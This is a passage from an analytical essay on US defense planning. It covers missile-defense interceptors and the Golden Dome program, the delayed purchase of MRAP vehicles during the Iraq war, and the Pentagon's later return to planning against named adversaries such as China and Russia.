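Aldridge had a good argument. If designers assume a slow missile without decoys and the enemy builds a faster one with decoys, they may have to start again. If they assume the hardest case, the country could go many years without any defense while it waits for a system that meets the requirement. Aldridge thought the usual process suited an aircraft such as the F-22 but not a collection of radars, interceptors and command networks that would mature at different times. Also, even an unreliable defense may be useful against an enemy with one or two missiles.

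Without a requirement, however, nobody can say how well the defense must perform. Suppose the Pentagon had required a defense able to stop five missiles, with four interceptors fired at each. If *p* is the chance that one interceptor hits, and each shot is independent, the chance of stopping one missile is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. The chance of stopping all five is that number raised to the fifth power.

| Chance that one interceptor hits | Chance of stopping one missile | Chance of stopping all five |
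|---|---|---|
| 25% | 68% | 15% |
| 50% | 94% | 72% |
| 75% | Over 99% | 98% |

If the requirement were, say, a 90 percent chance of stopping all five missiles, an interceptor that hits half the time would fall short, and the Pentagon would have to improve it or buy more. If the goal is only to field the best interceptor available, the same one counts as a first step. Delays and rising costs are also hard to judge when officials haven't said what should be ready by what date or what the money should buy.

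### The ground-based interceptors

On December 16, 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the deployment of missile defenses, with the first equipment to enter service in 2004. In the White House's *National Policy on Ballistic Missile Defense* (2002), he wrote that the United States would not have "a final, fixed missile defense architecture" and that the number and location of its defenses would change with the threat and the technology.

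The planners still had a kind of enemy in mind, though they did not specify the size of the attack. In the order, Bush named North Korea as a state developing missiles to coerce the United States, and argued that defenses would make such threats less useful. He also cited the 1999 law, which covered only limited attacks.

The main defense of the American homeland is the ground-based interceptor, a rocket stored in an underground silo. It carries a "kill vehicle" into space, which separates and destroys the incoming warhead by steering into it. The agency had been flight-testing early versions since 1997, and completed its first deployment at Fort Greely, Alaska, in 2004. *Missile Defense*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, reports that the Bush administration asked for $8.73 billion for the agency for fiscal 2006, including $3.3 billion for these interceptors.

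The force grew to 30 interceptors and later to 44. Twenty of the 44 carried an early kill vehicle, the CE-I, which had succeeded in two of its four intercept tests, the last in 2008. More than a third carried the newer CE-II, which had also succeeded in half its tests. These figures come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Damning new report chronicles missile defense slip-ups*, which also cites a finding that the test program had "less than 50 percent operational realism", a measure of how closely tests resemble real use.

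Two hits in four attempts are very weak evidence of an interceptor's true reliability. An interceptor that hit only 25 percent of the time would still get at least two hits in about a quarter of four-attempt series, and one that hit 75 percent of the time would get no more than two equally often. As the table shows, the chance of stopping five missiles is 15 percent with the less reliable interceptor and 98 percent with the more reliable one. The calculation also assumes that interceptors fail independently. If they share a design flaw, firing more of them doesn't help much.

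The agency did find a shared flaw, a design problem that emerged when it was already producing a new version of the interceptor. The cost of the flight tests needed to confirm that the interceptor worked rose from $236 million to about $1 billion, according to Defense Daily's report on GAO's review of fiscal 2011. GAO blamed "highly concurrent" acquisition, which means building a weapon while still designing and testing it.

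After three consecutive test failures, Congress ordered the Pentagon to explain how it would fix the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the answer came seven months late and, in GAO's view, lacked the detail Congress needed to judge it. The Missile Defense Agency later had some important successes. In the first salvo test, in March 2019, it fired two interceptors at a target representing an intercontinental missile and hit it, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Sees MDA Improvements But Still Wary Of NGI*.

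GAO could still check results against the agency's own plans. *Missile Defense* (2022) found that the agency again missed its delivery and testing goals in fiscal 2021 and carried out none of its planned cybersecurity tests of the whole system. But the agency sets those goals itself and can lower them. The full cost is even harder to check. Shephard Media's *GAO calls for MDA to change cost estimates* describes GAO's finding that the agency's estimates did not cover the whole life of its programs, and that it did not regularly update its flight test estimates with actual costs.

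The existing interceptors are nearing the end of their planned service life, and the Pentagon told GAO that it needs to begin fielding a replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, by 2028. This program has a definite condition for production, which is three intercept tests within two years. But Defense News' *Next gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky, watchdog says* (2024) reported that since 2006 the Missile Defense Agency had never completed more than two successful intercept tests in any two-year period. Each planned test is also harder than the last. The Pentagon already expected the program to cost a few billion dollars more than the agency's early estimate.

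### Ready before the threat

North Korea first tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in July 2017, nearly thirteen years after the deployment in Alaska. Defenders of the early deployment can point out that the United States already had interceptors in place. In a June 2017 memorandum, the Pentagon said the system could protect the country from multiple missiles that used basic countermeasures, according to ExecutiveGov, which cited a Reuters report. The agency had just intercepted a simulated intercontinental missile for the first time.

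The case for starting early is stronger than the case for the interceptors themselves. The Clinton administration set up a program office for national missile defense in April 1997 and hoped to deploy by 2003, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. Getting the first interceptors into the ground took about seven years. If the United States had waited to start until North Korea's test, the same timetable would have left it without a defense until about 2024.

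But the Pentagon did not have to produce so many interceptors before it knew they worked. The 1995 intelligence estimate, which Rumsfeld's commission had rejected, covered the years to 2010, and North Korea did not test an intercontinental missile in that period. The Pentagon could have used more of that time for testing. Instead, although the plan was to improve the system in stages, nearly half of the 44 interceptors still carried an early kill vehicle that the agency had last used in an intercept test in 2008.

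Rumsfeld's own rules allowed the agency to proceed more cautiously, by fielding a few interceptors and buying more after credible tests. Critics of the expensive repairs therefore have a better case against the speed of production than against the decision to plan without a fixed requirement. But a requirement the system had to meet before deployment would have made it harder to rush.

### Golden Dome

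On January 27, 2025, President Trump ordered a much larger defense, now called Golden Dome. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025), the order covers ballistic missiles, hypersonic weapons, advanced cruise missiles and newer kinds of air attack from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". In practice, this means nearly anything China, Russia or North Korea might fire. The order did not keep the Bush program's restriction to limited attacks.

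Estimates of Golden Dome's cost differ enormously. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) cites Trump's original figure and an earlier estimate from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes costs for Congress. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the program, gives an official figure slightly higher than Trump's. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made one of the first outside estimates, and CBO published a full estimate in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026).

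| Estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, May 2025 | The whole system, complete by the end of his term | $175 billion |
| CBO, 2025 | Space-based parts only, over 20 years | Up to $542 billion |
| American Enterprise Institute, 2025 | A range of possible systems | $250 billion to $2.4 trillion |
| Guetlein, 2026 | The program through 2035 | $185 billion |
| CBO, May 2026 | A system broadly matching Trump's order, over 20 years | $1.2 trillion |

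To estimate a cost, CBO had to choose which attack the system would defend against. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs*, David Mosher, CBO's director for national security analysis, says his team sized the system for a fairly large but plausible North Korean attack, or a "modest" Russian or Chinese one. He adds that CBO could not have priced the actual program because "nobody knows what they're building yet". Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) quotes CBO's warning that even the trillion-dollar system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

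Guetlein replied that CBO had taken old technology designed for a different mission and multiplied it. He may be right about some of the parts, since CBO mostly used existing systems as its baseline, and Mosher accepted that new technology might lower the cost over time. But Guetlein's office has kept the design secret and refused CBO's requests for briefings, so outsiders can't check his $185 billion figure. It is also unclear what the program includes. Bloomberg Government's *Golden Dome Funds Hide in Fiscal 2026 Missile Defense Line Items* (2026) found signs that the Pentagon was using the name as a catch-all for missile defense work it was already doing or had planned.

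On September 17, 2026, Guetlein narrowed the immediate aim. The first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing equipment to defend against an attack by a "rogue nation" or against a "coercive decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, depends on technology that isn't ready, such as directed-energy weapons. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) calls this the Pentagon's first public account of how it would realistically carry out Trump's order. The first stage is much closer to Bush's limited defense than to a shield against every adversary.

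Funding beyond that is uncertain. Guetlein said in August that the program had obligated 90 percent of its funding (*Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says*, Aerospace America, 2026). Trump asked for another $18 billion for fiscal 2027 through a budget bill that would need only Republican votes, but Senate Majority Leader John Thune indicated in September that it was unlikely to pass.

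The most disputed part is a fleet of armed satellites. Twelve companies have been competing for up to $3.2 billion in prizes to build prototypes, with flight tests due in 2027. Guetlein announced in August that all twelve had passed the first milestone. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă* reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that by December the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and several others from parts of the contest after disappointing results. Guetlein has said he won't go ahead with the satellites unless he can get them at an acceptable price. The program therefore has a stopping rule based on cost, but not yet one based on how much protection the country needs.

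### The method, the physics and the politics

Much of the difficulty would exist under any planning method. A kill vehicle has to hit a small object at very high speed, and a requirement wouldn't make that easier. The problem is worse for the satellites, because each one orbits the Earth and is usually too far from any launch site to help. CBO's design needs 7,800 of them to stop ten intercontinental missiles launched at nearly the same time, or 780 satellites per missile. Each satellite would cost $22 million and last about five years, so maintaining the fleet for twenty years would mean buying it roughly four times, for about $690 billion. CBO estimates that the whole layer would cost $743 billion. If an enemy could launch twenty missiles at once from the same area, the United States would have to roughly double the fleet or let some through.

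The enemy can also respond to the defense. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics in the 2000s objected that China would expand its missile forces in response to American defenses. If so, the Pentagon could make a fixed requirement outdated by meeting it. This supports Aldridge's preference for flexibility, but it is also a reason to ask early whether the attacker can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors.

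Politicians set the deadlines. In 1999, two years before Rumsfeld's review, Congress called for deployment as soon as possible. Bush later chose 2004, and Trump wanted his system finished before he left office. A Pentagon with a fixed requirement would have faced the same pressure and might have weakened the requirement. The early interceptors are only limited evidence that planning without a fixed enemy leads to endless buying. Their number rose only to 44, and unreliable designs and repeated testing also drove up costs.

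The planning method does explain why there is no agreed standard for judging any of this. Congress has begun to ask for one. Its fiscal 2026 defense law requires the Pentagon to report every year on Golden Dome's threat assessment, design, cost and schedule, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). An annual report doesn't bind the program as a formal requirement would. But Congress could compare each year's design with that year's threat assessment, and the Pentagon could revise both as it learned more, which is close to what the Secretary of the Air Force suggested in 2001.

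## Iraq, roadside bombs and the turn to current threats, 2003–2010

No real attack has tested the United States' homeland missile defenses, but in Iraq American forces met a danger they had not prepared for. The invasion began in March 2003, eighteen months after the Pentagon promised to plan for how enemies might fight, whoever they were. By June, insurgents were attacking American vehicles with homemade bombs, which they threw at first and later hid beside or under the roads. *MRAPs, Irregular Warfare, and Pentagon Reform* (Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons, 2009) reports that from the summer of 2005 to the spring of 2008, these bombs caused 50 to 80 percent of American deaths in the war.

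Most American troops traveled in Humvees, light vehicles with flat bottoms close to the ground. A better design already existed in the mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicle, or MRAP, an armored truck that rides high above the road and has a V-shaped hull to deflect blasts from below to the sides. Representative Duncan Hunter, a California Republican, pointed out that a vehicle one foot off the ground takes sixteen times the blast of one four feet off. This ratio follows if blast force falls with the square of the distance.

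### What the Pentagon knew before 2003

Mines caused 23 percent of American vehicle losses in World War II, 56 percent in Korea, 70 percent in Vietnam, 59 percent in the 1991 Gulf War and 60 percent in Somalia. These figures come from the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008), an audit of how the Marines handled the new vehicles. Rhodesia and South Africa had been building mine-resistant trucks since the 1970s. According to the audit, such designs had cut injuries from mines by as much as 60 to 70 percent and almost eliminated deaths.

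An Army report on the 1991 Gulf War recommended mine-resistant designs for all future tactical vehicles, the class that includes the Humvee. In 1994 another Army report, on Somalia, called the Humvee a "death trap" if it hit an antitank mine, even with the protection kit the Army had developed for that operation. The kit could withstand less than 12 pounds of explosive, and nearly two-thirds of antivehicle mines contained more. The report recommended a formal requirement for mine-resistant trucks, but eight years later the Army still had none. It had bought a few mine-resistant vehicles for Bosnia and Kosovo, and in May 2001 its operations staff ended an effort to buy more. Just before the invasion of Iraq, the Army warned its commanders to expect remote-controlled roadside bombs during the war and the occupation, but only 2 percent of its 110,000 Humvees had armor.

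Roadside bombs should have been an easy case for capabilities-based planning. Mines had destroyed American vehicles in wars against very different enemies, so planners could expect them in the next war without knowing who would lay them. Planners also didn't need to forecast a new technology, which was the weakest part of Rumsfeld's argument in 2001.

### The request of February 2005

Marine commanders can request urgently needed combat equipment outside the normal requirements process by submitting an urgent universal need statement. In December 2003 the I Marine Expeditionary Force used one to request 27 mine-resistant vehicles for its engineers, and the first arrived ten months later. On February 17, 2005, Brigadier General Dennis Hejlik, deputy commander of the force's units in Iraq, asked for 1,169 more, mostly for patrols and carrying troops. Purchasing officials had seen a draft the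 previous November and had already found nine possible suppliers. They thought deliveries could start in less than eighteen months.

The request went to the Marine Corps Combat Development Command, where a working group discussed the trucks' cost, breakdowns among the few already in Iraq, and whether such heavy vehicles suited a force meant to travel light. The latest version of its paper recommended buying a limited number immediately. In March the Corps' second-ranking officer asked for a study of replacing the Humvee with a mine-resistant vehicle. The auditors found no evidence that anyone did the study.

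In June, General Michael Hagee, the commandant, decided to replace every Marine Humvee in Iraq with a factory-armored version. This was a reasonable first step, because the armored Humvees were already in production and most bombs at that time struck vehicles from the side. The Marines needed 1,809, at a cost of about $415 million. The commander of Marine forces in the Pacific replied that the Corps needed more than armored Humvees, but in August the Combat Development Command stopped working on Hejlik's request. It never sent the request to the council that could have approved it, and an information technology specialist closed the file in November 2006.

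Nobody has admitted to deciding against the vehicles. Hagee told the auditors that he had not meant to rule them out. Lieutenant General James Mattis, who led the command, said he had directed his staff to keep working on a solution. Hejlik said he had wanted the trucks within two to five years because he expected insurgents to find a way around the armored Humvee. The Inspector General rejected Hejlik's account because the request described the need as urgent and gave it the highest priority. Insurgents began putting more bombs under vehicles in the summer of 2006, as Hejlik had expected.

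Commanders in western Iraq asked again in May and July 2006, this time for 1,185 vehicles and through a newer process that went to the Joint Staff. The Pentagon approved the request and awarded the first contracts in November, twenty-one months after Hejlik's request. Robert Gates succeeded Rumsfeld in December. On May 2, 2007, he made the vehicles the Pentagon's top purchasing priority.

By October the Pentagon had 8,800 MRAPs on order, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Department Background Briefing on Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles (MRAPS)* (2007), and Congress had just added $5.2 billion. By December 2008 there were 10,000 in Iraq. When production ended in 2012, manufacturers had built nearly 28,000, and the Pentagon had sent 24,059 to Iraq and Afghanistan, according to Parrish's *Biden, Carter Applaud Team MRAP as Production Ends* (2012). The MRAP program's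 *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Program Overview* (2012) puts the total appropriation at about $47.3 billion, or roughly $1.7 million per vehicle with support and upgrades. In fiscal 2010 the program cost more than the Missile Defense Agency.

### Where the time went

The Army and Marines arrived in Iraq without the vehicles partly because senior officials wrongly expected the troops to leave soon. That error doesn't explain the delay after February 2005, because by then the Pentagon's leaders had already moved irregular war up their list of concerns. Dudney (2005), in *Worrying Less About "Traditional" War*, reproduces charts from one of their briefings in which terrorism and insurgency had overtaken conventional war by 2004. The new priorities did not reach the officials handling Hejlik's request.

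Money was an obstacle mainly because the Marine Corps usually paid for urgent requests from extra war funding or by taking money from programs it had already approved, so a large request could threaten something the service wanted more. An MRAP cost between $600,000 and more than $1 million, compared with about $200,000 for an armored Humvee. As late as March 2007, Marine and Army generals told Congress that the vehicles were an "unfunded requirement". General Richard Cody said the Army had a valid requirement for only 335 when it prepared its latest war budget; members of Congress were eager to pay for more.

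Lamb and colleagues mainly blame the requirements process, followed by military cultures that undervalue irregular war. They assign little blame to the purchasing system, which delivered quickly once it had an approved requirement and money. But the services wrote the requirements, so the effects of the process are hard to separate from those of military culture. Pentagon experts advised the Iraqi army to get vehicles similar to MRAPs, while American planners considered them a poor fit for their own forces. The Marine Corps preferred to wait for a future vehicle that would be both mobile and well protected. Several months after Gates made MRAPs the top priority, officials told Congress that the services planned to put them in storage after the war. This suggests that what the services wanted from the process mattered more than its form.

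The organization set up to defeat roadside bombs received $12.4 billion from 2006 to 2008, but it concentrated on finding the bombers and their networks and had no authority to buy a fleet of armored trucks. Its efforts and the armored Humvees made the average bomb much less likely to cause casualties, but insurgents responded by planting more bombs.

### Did the vehicles save lives?

The Inspector General reports that a Marine was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured in an MRAP than in an armored Humvee. In January 2008 Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the Marine Corps, claimed that buying the vehicles in 2005 could have prevented hundreds of deaths and injuries, according to World Politics Review's *Marines to Pentagon*. His study led the Corps to request the audit.

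Lamb and colleagues also credit the vehicles with a large effect. When large deliveries of them began in November 2007, bombs caused almost 60 percent of American casualties in Iraq. Thirteen months later, the share was about 5 percent. But violence was falling throughout this period, after the United States sent more troops and made agreements with Sunni tribes. With fewer casualties, the share caused by any one weapon can change sharply from month to month.

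Their estimate of what earlier delivery could have achieved is even less reliable. One chart shows MRAPs reducing American deaths from 4,221 to 2,612, assuming they save 65 percent of those who would otherwise die. To save 1,609 people, that rate has to apply to about 2,475 deaths, or 59 percent of all Americans killed since March 2003. That is probably close to every death from a roadside bomb in the war, including people on foot and people killed before any truck could have arrived, so the chart gives an upper limit on how many lives the vehicles could have saved.

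The most careful attempt to separate the vehicles' effect from the general decline in violence is *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* (2011), by the economists Chris Rohlfs of Syracuse University and Ryan Sullivan of the Naval Postgraduate School. They used restricted military data on 424 Army units over 71 months. To get permission to publish, they disguised the country and called the vehicles Types 1, 2 and 3. Their 2010 slides, *The Cost-Effectiveness of the Army's Medium and Heavy Tactical Wheeled Vehicles*, had already identified these as light, medium and heavy vehicles in Iraq. The armored Humvee is a medium vehicle and the MRAP a heavy one.

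The Army replaced its vehicles at different times in different units, so the economists could relate each unit's monthly deaths to the number of vehicles of each type it had. Their strictest analyses compared each unit with itself over time and with other units in the same province during the same month. This removes the effects of lasting differences between units and of changes in the fighting that affected a whole province.

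They then divided the extra cost of a better vehicle by the number of deaths it prevented. Over three years, a medium vehicle cost $345,000 to buy, ship and run, and a heavy one cost $780,000. Replacing 100 medium vehicles with heavy ones therefore cost an extra $1.21 million a month. If preventing a death is worth $7.5 million, a figure economists commonly use, the switch had to prevent at least 0.16 deaths a month, or about one every six months, to justify its cost. The table gives the cost per life saved across seven versions of the analysis.

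| Type of unit | Light replaced by medium | Medium replaced by heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry | $1.1 million to $24.6 million | $15.8 million to $424 million in four versions; more deaths in three |
| Artillery, engineers, military police and others | $2.4 million to $72.6 million | $18.5 million to $1.51 billion in five versions; more deaths in two |
| Armored and cavalry | Never below $7.5 million | Never below $7.5 million |
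| Administrative and support | Little or no benefit | Little or no benefit |

Medium vehicles were good value for infantry in two of the three versions of the analysis that compared each unit with itself over time. The study found that heavy vehicles saved few if any additional lives. Armored and cavalry units seem to have suffered more deaths after receiving either type, perhaps because they then used tanks and other tracked vehicles less.

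Most of these estimates are imprecise, and Rohlfs and Sullivan were less cautious when they wrote for a wider audience in 2012. Inside Defense's *MRAP Money* quotes them saying that every seven medium vehicles bought for the infantry saved one life. That matches about 0.4 fewer deaths a month for every 100 vehicles, near the top of their range. At the bottom of the range, about 63 vehicles would have saved one life.

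The result for heavy vehicles depends greatly on timing. Units with MRAPs had casualties on an average of 0.1 days a month, compared with 0.44 for units with medium vehicles, because the MRAPs arrived after the worst of the fighting. When the economists roughly adjusted for this difference, the infantry's cost per life saved fell to between $1.4 million and $4.1 million, well within their limit. They call this evidence "very suggestive". If it is right, MRAPs were poor value in 2008 partly because the Pentagon had taken so long to order them.

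The Pentagon's MRAP office sharply criticized the data. Gayl also objected to the choice of control variables and wanted to measure deaths per attack. Rohlfs and Sullivan replied that vehicles can change when, where and how insurgents attack, so deaths per attack could fall without any change in total deaths. Deaths per attack is the better test of the armor, but total deaths are a better basis for judging the decision to buy it, because an MRAP could have been much safer than a Humvee when a bomb went off and still have saved few lives in a month with hardly any bombs. The two economists advised giving heavy vehicles only to the units in the most intense fighting, according to Breaking Defense (2012). Hejlik's request for 1,169 vehicles was much closer to that advice than the 28,000 the Pentagon eventually bought.

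### Gates and "real-world adversaries"

Gates used the slow delivery of MRAPs as a leading example of the Pentagon's resistance to preparing for irregular war. He wanted it to plan for "real threats, posed by real-world adversaries, with real limitations", as quoted in *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009), an Air Force Association editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He saw adversaries' limitations as a way to know when to stop buying. A real country has limited money and engineers, so planners can estimate what it could field by a certain date.

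In April 2009 Gates announced that he would end production of the F-22 at 187 aircraft and cancel the Future Combat Systems vehicles. No F-22 had flown a mission in Iraq or Afghanistan. Supporters in Congress tried to buy seven more, but in July the Senate voted 58 to 40 against the purchase after President Obama threatened a veto. Gates planned to add about 20,000 soldiers to the Army, while the Air Force shifted money towards drones and propeller-driven aircraft. He also issued a directive giving irregular war the same importance as conventional war.

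Critics of Rumsfeld's approach thought the turn to current threats was overdue. Ralph Peters, a columnist and retired Army officer, wrote that someone who found their hilltop house on fire and bought flood insurance instead of putting out the flames was suited to a job in the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

Peters's comparison fits the MRAP delay well but is weaker against the F-22, because an advanced fighter takes decades to develop, while a household can buy flood insurance in a week. Congress also paid for the MRAPs from war funds outside the regular budget, so the two programs were not competing directly for money, and the Marines could have had MRAPs in 2006 without canceling any fighters.

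The Air Force Association, which had an obvious interest in the F-22, warned in its editorial that planning for current dangers was crowding out planning for future ones. The Pentagon was using scenarios about particular countries in its next Quadrennial Defense Review, and planners find it easier to measure a present threat than a future one. The editorial's example was the F-117 stealth fighter, which the United States used to great effect in the 1991 Gulf War. Harold Brown had started the program as Secretary of Defense in the late 1970s, long before anyone expected that war. The Association considered neither method good enough alone and wanted a mixture of the two rather than a return to Rumsfeld's policy.

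The later history of both vehicles and fighters supports them. The first MRAPs were so large and heavy that troops reportedly left some unused in Afghanistan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* (2011), and the Pentagon had to buy a smaller version for the country's rough terrain. CSBA's *Of IEDs and MRAPs* (2007) had warned that a crash program could leave the military less prepared for other missions. By October 2012, Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter was predicting that a faster, lighter force would have little use for the trucks, according to *Pentagon shuts MRAP production line* (2012).

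Gates's estimate of a real adversary's limits was also wrong. In July 2009 he told an audience in Chicago that China was projected to have no fighters of the F-22's generation by 2020. China flew a prototype of one, the J-20, in January 2011 and put it into service before the end of the decade. Planners who rely on an enemy's limitations therefore need to leave room for error, though this case does not prove that the United States needed more than 187 F-22s, since it was also buying the F-35.

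### Why the forces weren't ready

The dates count against the view that capabilities-based planning failed its first real test in Iraq. An Army report recommended mine-resistant designs in 1991, almost ten years before Rumsfeld changed the planning method, and the Army stopped trying to buy more such trucks four months before the 2001 review. Rumsfeld's planners can fairly be criticized for not correcting the mistake, but they had only eighteen months before the invasion.

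More likely, nobody applied the approach to this kind of war. The Pentagon's shared scenarios focused on large conventional campaigns, and even Davis's list of possible wars did not include an occupation. If planners had followed his procedure, they might have noticed that troops have to move supplies along unsafe roads in many wars, and that mines could stop them. Instead, the services repeated their earlier pattern of rushing to get armored Humvees for Somalia, losing interest when the troops left, and rushing again for Bosnia. Still, this explanation can be too convenient, because defenders of any method can say it failed because it wasn't used properly. In its 2001 review, the Pentagon had promised to consider how enemies would fight, so leaving out the mine was partly a failure of the approach as the Pentagon practiced it.

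Neither explanation accounts for the twenty-one months between Hejlik's request and the first contracts. In February 2005 commanders knew the enemy, the weapon and the vehicle they wanted, so better planning could have added little. They needed a quick decision, and the Pentagon had procedures for making one. Besides the Marines' own system, a Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell had existed since September 2004 to meet the most urgent needs within 120 days, and the Joint Staff issued rules for urgent requests in July 2005. But those rules gave a service's staff no way to forward a request from its own troops to the Joint Staff. Hejlik's unit had left Iraq soon after he signed his request, so he was not there to press for it. In September 2007 the Navy's auditors concluded that the Marines' urgent-needs process "was not effective", according to POGO's *Government Audit*.

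Gates made the decision that had been missing, but the vehicles came quickly only because other people had prepared. Before the war, Army engineers had obtained a few prototypes for clearing mines, and several manufacturers already had working designs. If the Pentagon had had to invent the vehicle in 2007, Gates could not have put 10,000 of them in Iraq by the end of 2008, whatever priority he gave them. Keeping a few prototypes in use had cost very little compared with the $47 billion program that followed.

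In July 2008 the Marine Corps fixed the flaw in its process that had let Hejlik's request disappear, by requiring the Combat Development Command to send every urgent request to the council for a decision. The Inspector General also recommended that any request other services might share go to the regional commander and then to the Joint Staff, so that no single service could let it lapse.

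## The return to named adversaries, 2011–2026

When Robert Gates asked the Pentagon to plan for real-world adversaries, the most urgent ones were insurgents. In January 2012, as Congress was requiring cuts in defense spending, his successor, Leon Panetta, issued strategic guidance in the Department of Defense's *Sustaining U.S. Global Leadership* (2012). He announced that American forces would "rebalance toward the Asia-Pacific region" and named China and Iran as states trying to keep those forces out of their regions. In response, the Pentagon would develop a new stealth bomber, maintain its advantage under the sea, improve missile defenses and make its satellites harder to disable.

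The United States did not yet measure its whole force against China. The guidance called for forces able to defeat "any potential adversary", and Panetta still hoped for a cooperative relationship with China and a closer one with Russia. The military had to be able to defeat one capable state while denying a second aggressor its aims in another region, or at least inflicting unacceptable harm on it. This "win/deny" standard shaped several years of budgets, according to Hoffman's *U.S. Defense Policy and Strategy* (2016).

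*The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts that the Obama administration's 2014 review still treated China and Russia as potential partners as well as threats. After Russia occupied Crimea, the Islamic State threatened Baghdad, and China continued to press its neighbors, the administration drew up a new ranking of threats, with Russia first, followed by China, North Korea, Iran and terrorism.

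James Mattis, by then Secretary of Defense, announced the next strategy on January 19, 2018 (Garamone, *DoD Official*, 2018). Its public version, the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018), declared that competition between states had replaced terrorism as the department's main concern, and called long-term competition with China and Russia its "principal priorities". For decades, the United States had generally been able to send its forces where and when it wanted, but it now expected opposition on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.

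Elbridge Colby, the strategy's main author, wanted the Pentagon to give less priority to terrorists, insurgents, Iran and North Korea. The United States Studies Centre's *What is in Trump's new National Defense Strategy* explains that he also assumed the United States could sustain a war against only one major power at a time.

In 2022 the Biden administration ranked China ahead of Russia. The Department of Defense's *NDS Fact Sheet* calls China the "pacing challenge", meaning the competitor whose progress determines how good American forces need to be. It describes Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February, as posing "acute threats".

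| Strategy | Named adversaries | Standard for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | China and Iran, as states trying to keep American forces out | Defeat one aggressor and deny a second its aims |
| 2018 | China and Russia, with equal priority | Fight one major power at a time |
| 2022 | China first, then Russia | Prioritize China in the Indo-Pacific, then Russia in Europe |
| 2026 | China, after defense of the homeland | Fight one major war while allies handle a second |

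Planners returned to named adversaries more because of what China and Russia did than because of any argument about planning methods. War on the Rocks, an online defense journal, called capabilities-based planning "unavoidable" after the Cold War because the United States could foresee no opponent of similar strength. Once the United States had such an opponent, planners could again study a particular war in detail. Tight budgets also encouraged the change, because officials who have to make cuts need to know which dangers matter less.

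But naming the enemy did not settle how much to buy. In 2016 Hoffman listed Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as the main state challengers and described four forces the next administration could build. They ranged from six Army divisions to twelve and from about 240 ships to 346, at a cost of roughly $500 billion to just over $600 billion a year. The differences came from choices about how many wars to fight at once, how much to rely on allies, and whether to keep forces near likely battlefields. Gates had hoped planners could use an adversary's limits to decide when to stop buying, but they would have faced these choices even with perfect knowledge of the adversaries.

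### Pietrucha, Burke and Mattis

Colonel Michael Pietrucha made the most detailed case for returning to named enemies in a 2015 USNI News article. He argued that the Pentagon had stopped studying opponents and was preparing to fight a collection of weapons. An imaginary enemy has no geography, allies, objectives or preferred way of fighting, so a planner can't look for its particular weaknesses.

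Pietrucha's model was AirLand Battle, the doctrine the Army unveiled in 1981 for fighting the Soviet Union and its allies in Central Europe. The Army knew the terrain, the likely routes of attack and the enemy's supply system, and designed its equipment and training around them. He credits this work with producing the force that won the 1991 Gulf War. But that force fought a different enemy, in a desert, so its success is also evidence that abilities developed for one war can be useful in another.

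Pietrucha also used the example of a short-range stealth fighter, which would have been valuable in Europe in 1990 because NATO had many airfields there, most hardened against attack. Distances in the Pacific are much greater. Against China, he wrote, short-range fighters could operate only from Okinawa, which Chinese missiles might obliterate, so range and payload mattered far more than stealth. This is a good argument for studying where a war would happen, but a weaker one against the 2001 policy, because the short-range stealth fighter the Air Force was buying in that decade, the F-22, came out of planning against the Soviet Union. Panetta had also promised a new bomber three years before Pietrucha asked for more attention to bombers.

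Pietrucha was less convincing on deterrence. He listed opponents that capabilities-based planning had failed to deter, including al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Russia and North Korea. But al-Qaeda carried out the September 11 attacks before the Pentagon published its 2001 review, and North Korea kept up its provocations while American planners were preparing specifically for a war against it. He did not compare these failures with the record of threat-based planning.

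Much of what Pietrucha wanted was already in Paul Davis's procedure, which allows planners to study real enemies. Pietrucha's criticism applies mainly to the wording of the 2001 review and to the officials who took it as a reason to avoid scenarios about specific countries.

Sharon Burke, a former assistant secretary of defense under President Obama, suspected a simpler motive. In January 2015 she wrote that the phrase really meant that the Pentagon no longer knew who its enemy was but "wanted really big weapons programs, anyway". Future Combat Systems, the Army's canceled set of new vehicles, is evidence for her view. But people who want large weapons programs can evidently justify them with a named enemy too. After the Pentagon named China and Russia in 2018, it called for "increased and sustained investment", and the first Trump administration carried out a substantial buildup. By January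 2026, CSIS reported, Trump was calling for a defense budget of $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027.

Mattis had raised a political objection in 2009, as the Marine general leading U.S. Joint Forces Command. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted him as saying that in abandoning a threat-based approach, "we also divorced ourselves from [public] support, perhaps". In 2018, he announced the strategy that named China and Russia as the Pentagon's priorities.

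His "perhaps" was appropriate. Congress gave the Pentagon much more money in the years after 2001, even excluding war costs, so dropping named enemies did not obviously make defense harder to fund. Mattis may still have been right that the public understands a plan more easily when it includes an opponent. Les Aspin seems to have made a similar judgment in 1993, when he chose wars with Iraq and North Korea over generic ones.

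### Known gaps and possible ones

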